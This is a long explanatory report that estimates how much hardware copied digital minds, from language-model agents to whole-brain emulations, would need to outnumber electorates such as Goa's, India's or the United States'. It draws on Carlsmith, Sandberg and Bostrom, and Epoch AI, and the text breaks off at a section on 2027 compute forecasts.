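# How fast copied digital minds could outnumber human voters: the computing-cost arithmetic

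## The question and the equation behind every estimate

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on computer hardware. It could be a brain emulation, which reproduces the working of a particular brain by modelling parts such as neurons and synapses, or an AI agent with no biological original. No country gives software a vote. If one did, the owner of a digital mind could copy it like any other file, and each separately running copy (an instance) would be another voter. Anyone with enough hardware could create an entire electorate. Most of the arithmetic for how much hardware that would take fits in one equation with six factors.

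### Why copying changes an election

A human voter takes about 18 years to produce, while a software voter can be made by copying a file onto available hardware. In India, for example, a person must have turned 18 by a cut-off date to join the electoral roll, according to Hindustan Times' *Draft electoral rolls for SSR published in 13 states, 3 UTs* (2026), and most democracies use the same age. Somebody has to feed, house and teach the future voter until then, and the voter may grow up to disagree with whoever paid for their upbringing.

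*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines the political consequences of copying digital minds. Like any software, they can easily be copied exactly as long as there are computers to run them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that manufacturers will keep building computers while the machines' output covers their cost, which has fallen enormously over time. So even if people can afford only a few digital minds at first, the number could grow exponentially or faster until something else runs short, and population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within part of one lifetime. An owner who deletes one mind can also replace it immediately with a mature copy of the newest edition, whereas human parents wait nine months for a baby.

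Digital minds could gain political control without fraud or hostility. If they have at least the moral status of humans, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to that control once they form an enormous supermajority. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this includes control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. To avoid that outcome, a society would have to favour humans over minds of equal standing or restrict how digital minds reproduce, and either policy would look illiberal if a government applied it to people. To resolve this, Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would accept for themselves. They expect that if humans could create exact duplicates of themselves at will, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For instance, the creator of the duplicates might have to share one vote with them.

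Bostrom and Shulman's later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of theses they call very tentative, puts the choice more bluntly. They write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must "either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". Because these minds are reliable supporters, the new majority votes for its maker's interests, whereas in the 2020 argument it votes for its own. Both versions depend on how many minds a given amount of hardware can hold.

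Others had raised the same worry about "ems", the economist Robin Hanson's word for emulated people. In comments on *Ideas wanted*, a forum post about democracy in a world of ems, one reader noted that parents can already have children and teach them their values, but the children must wait 18 years to vote. Another proposed that a person who makes a copy should split their vote with it. Under that rule, copying would not add votes, so there would be no need to calculate how many copies someone could run. A waiting period would still let copies add votes, but at a higher cost. If a new instance had to run continuously for 18 years before voting, its owner would pay for 18 years of computing before gaining a vote.

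In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or just another run of the same one. If it is the same person, a million identical copies might deserve one vote between them. The arithmetic uses the simplest rule, which gives every instance one full vote from the moment it starts.

All of this is hypothetical, and public opinion might keep it that way. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert guessed that 30% of citizens would favour civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm. This suggests that the experts expected most citizens to resist such rights, but it is weak evidence about voting rights because fifty people answered the question and "civil rights" is a broader phrase than "the vote".

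Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a digital mind will need less to live on than a human does. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that they offer hardly any argument for this and cite no source. The complaint is fair, and the voting argument depends on how much a digital mind costs to run. If one always-running mind (one active 24 hours a day at about the pace of human thought) took a warehouse of machines, nobody could afford enough of them to outnumber human voters. The reply also objects that outnumbering humans is different from being better than humans at turning resources into well-being. That difference matters for the ethics of the original paper, but not for an election, where only the number of voters counts.

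### The equation

The number of voters that a stock of hardware can sustain is:

voters = (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × share given to voters) ÷ (FLOP/s per running mind × duty cycle)

The numerator is the useful computing the owner devotes to voters each second. The denominator is the computing one voter uses per second, averaged over time.

- Chips are the AI processors that the owner controls. Models of chip differ in speed, so it helps to convert them all into H100-equivalents, one of which is the computing capacity of a single H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.
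- A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them done per second. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s (a thousand trillion) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work.
- Utilization is the share of that peak that does useful work. It stays below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data. The examples below assume 0.3, purely for illustration.
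- The share given to voters is what remains after the owner's other uses, such as training new models or serving customers. For an AI agent, staying awake means inference, which is running a trained model as opposed to training it.
- FLOP/s per running mind is the computing that one instance needs while it thinks at human pace.
- Duty cycle is the share of the time for which an instance actually runs. It is 1 for an always-running mind, and at 0.1 ten minds could take turns on the hardware of one.

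Suppose an owner uses a million H100-equivalents only to run voters. At a utilization of 0.3, they supply 3 × 10^20 useful FLOP/s. If each mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s and never sleeps, that is enough for 300,000 voters. Because the factors only multiply and divide, an error in any one of them changes the estimate by the same factor. Doubling the utilization, for example, doubles the number of voters. The equation covers only arithmetic speed. Each running instance also uses high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the chip, and if that fills up first, the true number is lower.

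A buyer of votes would not pay for faster minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, and they cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would at first take close to double the hardware. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would therefore need roughly as much hardware as a thousand minds running at human speed, but under one person, one vote it would still have only one vote.

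For somebody with money and no chips the same relation takes a shorter form:

voters = annual budget ÷ price of a mind-year

A mind-year is one instance running for one year at human pace. Its price is the yearly cost of a chip (purchase spread over its working life, plus electricity, buildings and staff) multiplied by the number of chips one mind uses. That number is FLOP/s per running mind ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization). The budget here includes only spending on voters, so the share factor drops out. The formula assumes that minds run continuously.

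### Three reference cases

Most of the disagreement is about FLOP/s per running mind, and it is very large. Three cases mark out the range.

In the agent case, a voter is a language-model agent running at the pace of human thought, which takes roughly 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That figure is the number of operations the model performs per token multiplied by the number of tokens per second that matches a person's thinking. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

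The brain-match case assumes that each digital voter runs on 10^15 FLOP/s, a common estimate of the computing power needed to match what the human brain can do, regardless of the program used.

In the emulation case, each voter needs 10^18 FLOP/s or more because a brain emulation has to compute what the parts of the brain are doing, including activity that a more efficient design might leave out.

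The example's million chips would run 60 million to 300 million agents, 300,000 brain-match minds or 300 emulations. An emulation needs a million times as much computing power as an agent does at the lowest estimate.

Current and near-term AI systems would be the cheapest digital voters, but their claim to a vote is also the easiest to dispute. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, but they say only that it is not obvious whether these AI systems are conscious to any degree. Emulations, which nobody can yet build, would have the stronger moral case for a vote.

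### How many votes it takes

Goa, an Indian state, can serve as an example of a small electorate. Its roll had about 1.06 million voters after a recent revision, according to ABP Live's *SIR Shrinks Voter Base By Up To 13.24% Across 5 Poll-Bound States*. Some sovereign states are far smaller, such as Tuvalu, which has around ten thousand inhabitants, including children.

The United States had 211,144,275 active registered voters on 5 November 2024, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026). The Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) puts the number who voted at about 158 million, or nearly 65% of citizens of voting age.

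India's total is harder to estimate. The Election Commission of India's *Commission to address decades long issue of duplicate EPIC numbers* (2025) reports over 990 million names on the register in March 2025. Since then the Commission has been rebuilding the rolls, state by state, in a Special Intensive Revision. The first two phases cut about 58.4 million electors in 13 states and territories, according to Raj's *How much did India's voter rolls shrink after SIR?* Karnataka then lost almost 10 million more, or 18% of its roll, according to Hindustan Times' *9.97 million names deleted in Karnataka final electoral roll after SIR revision* (2026). ABP Live's figures for Punjab, Uttarakhand and Manipur add up to about 2.3 million further deletions. Hindustan Times' *Special Summary Revision* (2026) reports about 5 million additions in November 2026. Together these figures give a total of roughly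 925 million. This is provisional, because in early November the intensive revision was still under way or only just complete in ten states and territories and had not begun in three, according to The Indian Express' *Voter rolls expand by 1-3% across states in first post-SIR draft*. Even a 10% error would matter little, because estimates of the computing needed to run a mind vary by a factor of a million.

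Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a world population of 8.30 billion in July 2026, based on United Nations projections. About 6.30 billion of them are 15 or older, according to the age groups in *World*, an online population pyramid. There are about 133 million people at each year of age among the young, so subtracting those aged 15 to 17 leaves about 5.9 billion adults.

Outnumbering an electorate takes far more instances than deciding an election. An owner would need a little over 158 million instances to outvote every American who voted in 2024, if all those people voted against them. But human voters split. If a candidate trails by 1% of the votes cast, about 1.6 million instances all voting for that candidate would be enough to win. If a quarter of the instances voted for the opponent instead, their ballots would cancel out another quarter, and the owner would need twice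 as many.

Real margins can be far thinner than 1%. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by a certified margin of 537 votes out of nearly six million. On that count, 538 more votes for Al Gore in Florida would have made him president.

The table converts each target into H100-equivalents. It assumes that the minds run all the time, utilization is 0.3, all the chips are used to run voters, and there is enough memory.

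| Target | Votes | Chips, agent case | Chips, brain-match case | Chips, emulation case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturning Florida's 2000 margin | 538 | 2 to 9 | 1,800 | 1.8 million |
| Matching Goa's roll | 1.06 million | 3,500 to 18,000 | 3.5 million | 3.5 billion |
| Matching US active registered voters | 211 million | 0.7 to 3.5 million | 700 million | 700 billion |
| Matching India's roll (approximate) | 925 million | 3 to 15 million | 3 billion | 3 trillion |
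| Matching the world's adults (approximate) | 5.9 billion | 20 to 100 million | 20 billion | 20 trillion |

The money form of the equation expresses the same targets as price ceilings. With $1 billion a year, someone could run as many minds as Goa has registered voters if a mind-year cost no more than about $945. The ceiling is $4.74 for the American register, about $1.08 for India's, and 17 cents for all the world's adults. For the 538 votes in Florida, it is nearly $1.9 million per mind-year.

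## How much computing an emulated or brain-matching mind needs

Researchers disagree widely about the FLOP/s needed per running mind, partly because they are estimating different things. Some estimate the computing needed to do whatever a human brain can do, using any program that works, which gives the brain-match case's 10^15 FLOP/s. Others estimate the computing needed to emulate a particular brain, so that the software has that person's memories and would vote as that person would. Those estimates range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

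*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating and emulating a person with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing, because it reproduces the internal causes of the person's behaviour.

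If a law gave the vote to any mind with human abilities, each digital voter would need only enough computing to match a brain's abilities. Limiting the vote to emulated people would raise that requirement at least a thousandfold on these figures.

### Enough computing to match a brain

The most thorough estimate of the computing needed to match the brain is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. Each method estimates an amount of computing that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do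 the job of that steel, but a better design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's working parts. Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals that the cell sends, so a model can leave out or summarise everything else. His total has three parts:

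total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling mechanisms

Most of the cost of standard signalling comes from spikes arriving at synapses:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse

- At the low end, 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s.
- At the high end, 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s.

One FLOP is enough for a very simple model of how a spike affects the receiving neuron, and 100 FLOP leaves room for complications. Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which over 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The middle of each synapse-related range on a logarithmic scale (about 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP) gives 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also his median guess for a model of this type.

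He expects learning to fit within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow, though he calls learning a significant source of uncertainty. Other signalling mechanisms, such as chemical signals that spread between cells, add little to his total because they are slower, rarer, less precise or less clearly relevant to performing tasks.

The firing rate is one of the easier inputs to dispute. Carlsmith notes that many other estimates assume a higher one, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings from human cortex and hippocampus frequently average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second. A rate of 4 would quadruple the high-end figure. More elaborate models of neurons could raise the total much further. One neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a single neuron could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The requirement could also be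 lower, because neurons may duplicate one another's work and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower requirement more convincing than those for a higher one.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, often the retina, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10^9 calculations per second, assuming it only detects edges and motion. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his estimate scales to 10^12 to 10^15. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its output need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales to 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain. Carlsmith counts this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is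 too low, because the networks may use much more computing than the task requires.

A comparison with the visual cortex gives a lower estimate. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains roughly 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling by neuron count gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is surely too low, because the network only sorts images into a fixed list of categories, makes mistakes that people would not, and does none of the visual cortex's other work.

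The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If computing equivalent to one FLOP always erases at least one bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doubts that the argument is conclusive but thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this limit.

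The communication method uses the amount of information moving around the brain to estimate the brain's computing capacity. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and says he has not vetted the resulting estimates.

He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He also warns that the science is unsettled and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. The brain-match case therefore rests on one careful person's median estimate, which could plausibly be a hundred times too high or too low. The direct estimates for language-model agents later in this report are based on measurements of software and don't rely on neuroscience.

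### What FLOP/s leaves out

A common objection is that FLOP/s is a poor measure of a brain. The brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, and fast arithmetic is useless if a computer cannot store the model or move data quickly enough. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich faced the storage problem in 2005 when he simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. Storing the synapses would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the connections as needed. One second of brain activity took 50 days to compute.

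Carlsmith accepts much of this. He says that FLOP/s is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling, and he does not assume that the brain performs anything like FLOPs. In his view, asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to a brain makes as little sense as asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. But he replies that even with enough memory and bandwidth, the computer must still do the arithmetic, so that part is worth estimating separately. He therefore assumes that there is enough of everything else.

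That is a good defence of the estimate, but it means nobody can conclude from the estimate that a particular machine with 10^15 FLOP/s could run a human-level mind.

### Emulating a particular brain

The standard estimates for emulation come from a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes eleven levels of detail at which software might model a brain, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics. It estimates the FLOP/s needed to run a human brain in real time at eight of these levels.

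| Level | What the model adds | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual neurons, their spikes and the changing state of synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 1 million |
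| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression | 10^26 | 10 million |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of groups of joined proteins | 10^27 | 100 million |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those groups sit inside the cell | 10^30 | 1 billion |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10^43 | 310 trillion |

Each FLOP/s figure is the number of things modelled, times the operations per update, times the updates per second. A finer level of detail usually raises several of these at once, so the figure jumps. A spiking network has 10^15 connections, each needing 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second. An electrophysiological model divides neurons into 10^15 small compartments and solves equations for the currents in each, at about 1,000 FLOP per update and 10,000 updates a second. The number of things modelled stays the same, so memory barely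 grows while the arithmetic grows a thousandfold. Modelling the chemistry takes ten times as many compartments, with about a hundred substances in each, which multiplies the arithmetic by another thousand. Modelling single molecules requires 10^15 updates a second.

Some of the printed figures are inconsistent. The factors for a spiking network multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. The electrophysiology total is right if each update costs 1,000 FLOP, but the table labels that cost "per ms", which would make the total 10^21. An appendix gives only 1.2 × 10^18 for a similar model, apparently because it treats a cost per millisecond as a cost per second. These discrepancies matter less than the choice of emulation level, which can change the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

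Nobody yet knows which level of detail is enough, and Zanichelli and colleagues list this as a central unresolved question. Emulation is practical only if, below some scale, the details stop affecting the larger behaviour, just as a programmer can ignore the voltages inside a chip. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected that scale to be between the spiking network and the metabolome. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might have to track protein complexes. One participant, John Fiala, argued that a spiking network was the minimum needed to capture what makes an individual brain distinct, and that a full account would probably need the metabolome or finer. So 10^18 FLOP/s is the optimistic end of the workshop's range.

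Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 and the estimate of 10^18 in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap are both for networks of spiking neurons, and most of the gap comes from the counting method. Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse a thousand times a second, while Carlsmith counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, which he estimates happens once a second or less.

A formula for simulation cost that Sandberg and Bostrom take from earlier work shows how much this could save:

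cost per second = (cost per neuron update × neurons ÷ time step) + (cost per spike × firing rate × neurons × synapses per neuron)

With 10^11 neurons, a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, and 10,000 synapses and one spike per second for each neuron, the simulation performs 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 synapse updates per second. At 10 FLOP per update, the total is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, one-fiftieth of the printed figure. This saving is available only if the program can wait until a spike arrives at a synapse to calculate the synapse's new state. That is possible for simple neuron models but becomes harder as the models include more biological detail.

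Newer figures also fall between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, using models with one to five compartments per neuron. If a human neuron needs the same, 86 billion of them need about 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes of memory. This scaling is crude because human and mouse neurons have different numbers of synapses.

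### What real simulations have needed

Supercomputers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, though slowly and with invented wiring. In one of two examples described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The simulation used 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer and ran 578 times slower than real time. K could do about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so matching the speed of a living brain at the same efficiency would have taken about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The roadmap's formula of 10 FLOP per synapse, a thousand times a second, gives only 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s for that many synapses. Practical simulations can evidently need about a hundred times more computing than estimates on paper suggest.

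Lu and colleagues simulated a whole brain of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. The processors had about 224 terabytes of memory in total, or less than five bytes per synapse. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. If speed increased in proportion to the number of processors, running in real time would have taken 0.9 to 1.7 million of them. Such perfect scaling is unlikely, because the processors have to exchange spikes constantly.

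Lu and colleagues used brain scans that cannot show individual cells to set the density of neurons in their model and the likelihood of connections between them. They then tuned the model until its activity resembled that of people in a scanner. The model could predict to some extent how participants would rate emotional images, but it did not contain anyone's memories.

The latest work is larger or more detailed. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator at a scale of 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. That is about twice as many synapses as Lu and colleagues used, and it reaches the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a real brain. *CerebroSim* also describes a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes. That simulation sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10^15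 FLOP/s, or about 800 million per neuron. At the same rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Running them in real time would take more if the mouse simulation ran slower than a living mouse.

### Why scanning and software may come first

Nobody has emulated a human brain or has the data to do so. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers had fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

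Imaging an entire human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. The raw images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, an eighth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025, though compression could shrink them about a hundredfold. In recent work on larval zebrafish, reconstruction cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. But automation is improving quickly. One system, PATHFINDER, reportedly lets people check tracings 84 times faster.

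Emulating a brain would take more than a complete wiring diagram, because electron microscopes show which neurons connect but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly one affects another. Recordings of living brains could help supply this information, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. Developers would have to learn from small animals how structure determines activity, then apply those rules to people. So far, models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce basic behaviours.

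In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for scanning facilities. Under their more optimistic trend, $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019, and under their slower trend, by 2042. Carlsmith reports that Fugaku, a billion-dollar project, reached about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, so the 2019 forecast overestimated computing per dollar by a factor of roughly 2,500. Cheaper computing would not supply the missing brain data, though, and that lack could delay the first emulation until long after the hardware was ready. The number of voters would depend on hardware only once one emulation was running, because its owner could then copy it without any more scanning.

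### Chips per mind

An H100 at 0.3 utilization supplies about 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. Dividing each estimate by that rate gives the number of chips needed for the arithmetic. An H100 also has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so dividing the memory an emulation needs by 80 gigabytes gives the number of chips needed to hold it.

| Estimate | FLOP/s per mind | H100s for the arithmetic | H100s for the memory |
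|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 0.03 | No estimate |
| Carlsmith, median (brain-match case) | 10^15 | 3.3 | No estimate |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 330 | No estimate |
| Zanichelli and colleagues' mouse figures, scaled up | 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 86 to 1,100 | 16,000 to 32,000 |
| Spiking network (emulation case) | 10^18 | 3,300 | 100,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 33 million | 125,000 |
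| Metabolome | 10^25 | 33 billion | 12.5 million |

An emulation needs enough chips for both its memory and its arithmetic, so the larger of the two chip counts sets the requirement. For the simpler emulations, the memory count is larger by a factor of about 30 or more, which fits Zanichelli and colleagues' finding that memory and the links between processors now limit mammal-sized simulations more than raw speed does. For emulations at the level of electrophysiology or finer, the arithmetic count is larger.

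The arithmetic column also understates how much hardware emulations would need, because it assumes an H100 runs at its peak speed. The chip reaches that speed only when it multiplies large blocks of 16-bit numbers, which suits language models. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which brain simulations often use, it runs at about a fifteenth of that speed.

Overturning the Florida result would take 1.8 million H100s for the calculations alone, but about 54 million if each spiking-network emulation had to keep its own 8,000 terabytes in the chips' fast memory.

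## How much computing a human-level language-model agent needs

A single H100 could run between two and a few hundred language-model agents at human pace, while one emulation needs thousands of H100s. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how many tokens an agent must read and write to match an hour of human thought.

### From parameters to FLOP/s

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token it makes a forward pass, which is a single run through its parameters (the numbers that developers set by training). Every parameter that takes part costs one multiplication and one addition, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis from a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. That gives a simple rule:

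FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

The rule counts only active parameters because many large models use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, so the rule gives 64 billion FLOP per token. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier text. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer, so the rule underestimates the computing needed for agents that consult a long history.

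Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which would mean 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

The other ingredient is the pace of thought, which Epoch AI takes to be about 380 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 8.4 tokens a second, 240,000 in an eight-hour working day, or 730,000 in 24 hours. Multiplying the two ingredients gives:

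8.4 tokens per second × 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token = 0.8 × 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The agent case uses this figure, rounded, and is 200 to 1,000 times lower than the brain-match case. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a similar figure for a forward pass, 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP. At that rate, a computer with the brain's estimated capacity could do the arithmetic for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Human thought at 380 words a minute is equivalent to fewer than nine tokens a second.

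The figure of 380 words a minute is open to question. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* counts only inner speech, which runs at about 260 words a minute but occurs in only about 23% of the moments that researchers sampled. Over 16 waking hours that makes 57,000 words, or 76,000 tokens, about a tenth of Epoch AI's rate. Counting only inner speech probably underestimates thought, since people also think without words, but nobody has shown that a second of wordless thought is equivalent to 8.4 tokens.

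### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" a company like OpenAI could run. A digital worker is enough AI to do what one person does in an eight-hour day, on tasks that AI can already perform.

Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total and assumed that 44% of them, or 480,000, went to inference. It also assumed that the chips run at 5% to 30% of their peak speed in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit arithmetic. That gives about 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, the chips could process roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

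Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT probably handled about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. If each message used 4,000 tokens, and outside developers' software added another 25%, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least plausible for a company of OpenAI's size.

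Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the 240,000 in a human working day gives about 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought, so Epoch AI made another calculation with data from METR, which tests AI systems on tasks that people have also been timed on. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person about an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people.

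Combining both counts, Epoch AI arrived at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The METR-based count is so much lower because it is based on agents that finish work as quickly as a person. At 8.4 tokens a second, an agent would need between 3.3 and 33 hours to process the tokens GPT-5 used on a one-hour task. To finish in one hour, it would have to run 3.3 to 33 times faster, and it would use as much computing as that many agents running at the pace of human thought. The ratio depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than you would expect from a human translator's thinking time.

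Thinking pace seems the more natural measure for an election, since a slow worker's vote counts as much as a fast one's. The METR-based count would matter more if the law gave votes only to software that could do a person's work as quickly as a person.

### Minds per chip

Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers each work eight hours a day, so they are equivalent to about 2.3 million minds running 24 hours a day. That is about five minds for each of the 480,000 H100-equivalents. Converted the same way, the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to about 200 minds per H100-equivalent.

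Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 480,000 H100-equivalents gives about 40 million tokens a day for each. The number of minds one H100-equivalent can run depends on how many tokens each mind uses a day.

| What one mind has to match | Tokens per mind in 24 hours | Minds per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Human inner speech only | 76,000 | 520 |
| Human thought at 380 words a minute | 730,000 | 54 |
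| Human output on software tasks, at GPT-5's most frugal | 2.4 million | 16 |
| Human output on software tasks, at GPT-5's most wasteful | 24 million | 1.7 |

The figure of 54 minds at thinking pace is slightly below the reference case's range of 60 to 300 at a utilization of 0.3. This is mainly because 19 trillion tokens a day is near the bottom of the range that Epoch AI calculated from hardware alone.

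Epoch AI also compares its result with the older method of dividing available computing power by the amount a brain needs. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 10^25 FLOP a day supports about 100,000 workers, which Epoch AI calls "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate. But 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. The count of 80 million workers doesn't explain the 500 either, since it would give a ratio of 800. The hours also differ, because the 100,000 brains run around the clock while the 7 million workers stop after eight hours. If both run around the clock, the counts are 2.3 million and about 116,000 (the unrounded number of brains), a ratio of about 20.

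A figure derived from prices falls near the bottom of the table. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour on tasks that models already solve, which amounts to two minds per chip. The calculation starts from METR data suggesting that $80 of model use replaced about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour, which is half the hourly price of renting an H100 from Amazon. This method infers hardware use from prices, so a change in the profit margins of AI companies or cloud providers would change the estimate even if the models used the same chips.

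*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, about the same as Epoch AI's figure for one company. It assumes that each worker writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, or 2.9 million tokens per working day. That rate is within the METR-based range and twelve times the pace of human thinking. The estimate leaves out the computing needed to process what the agent reads.

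### Copies and speed in a forecast for 2027

Forecasts often give a number of copies and a speed, which must be multiplied together to compare them with a number of voters. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is one such forecast, written as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated during 2027. Its numbers are predictions from April 2025, well before the agents of 2026 existed.

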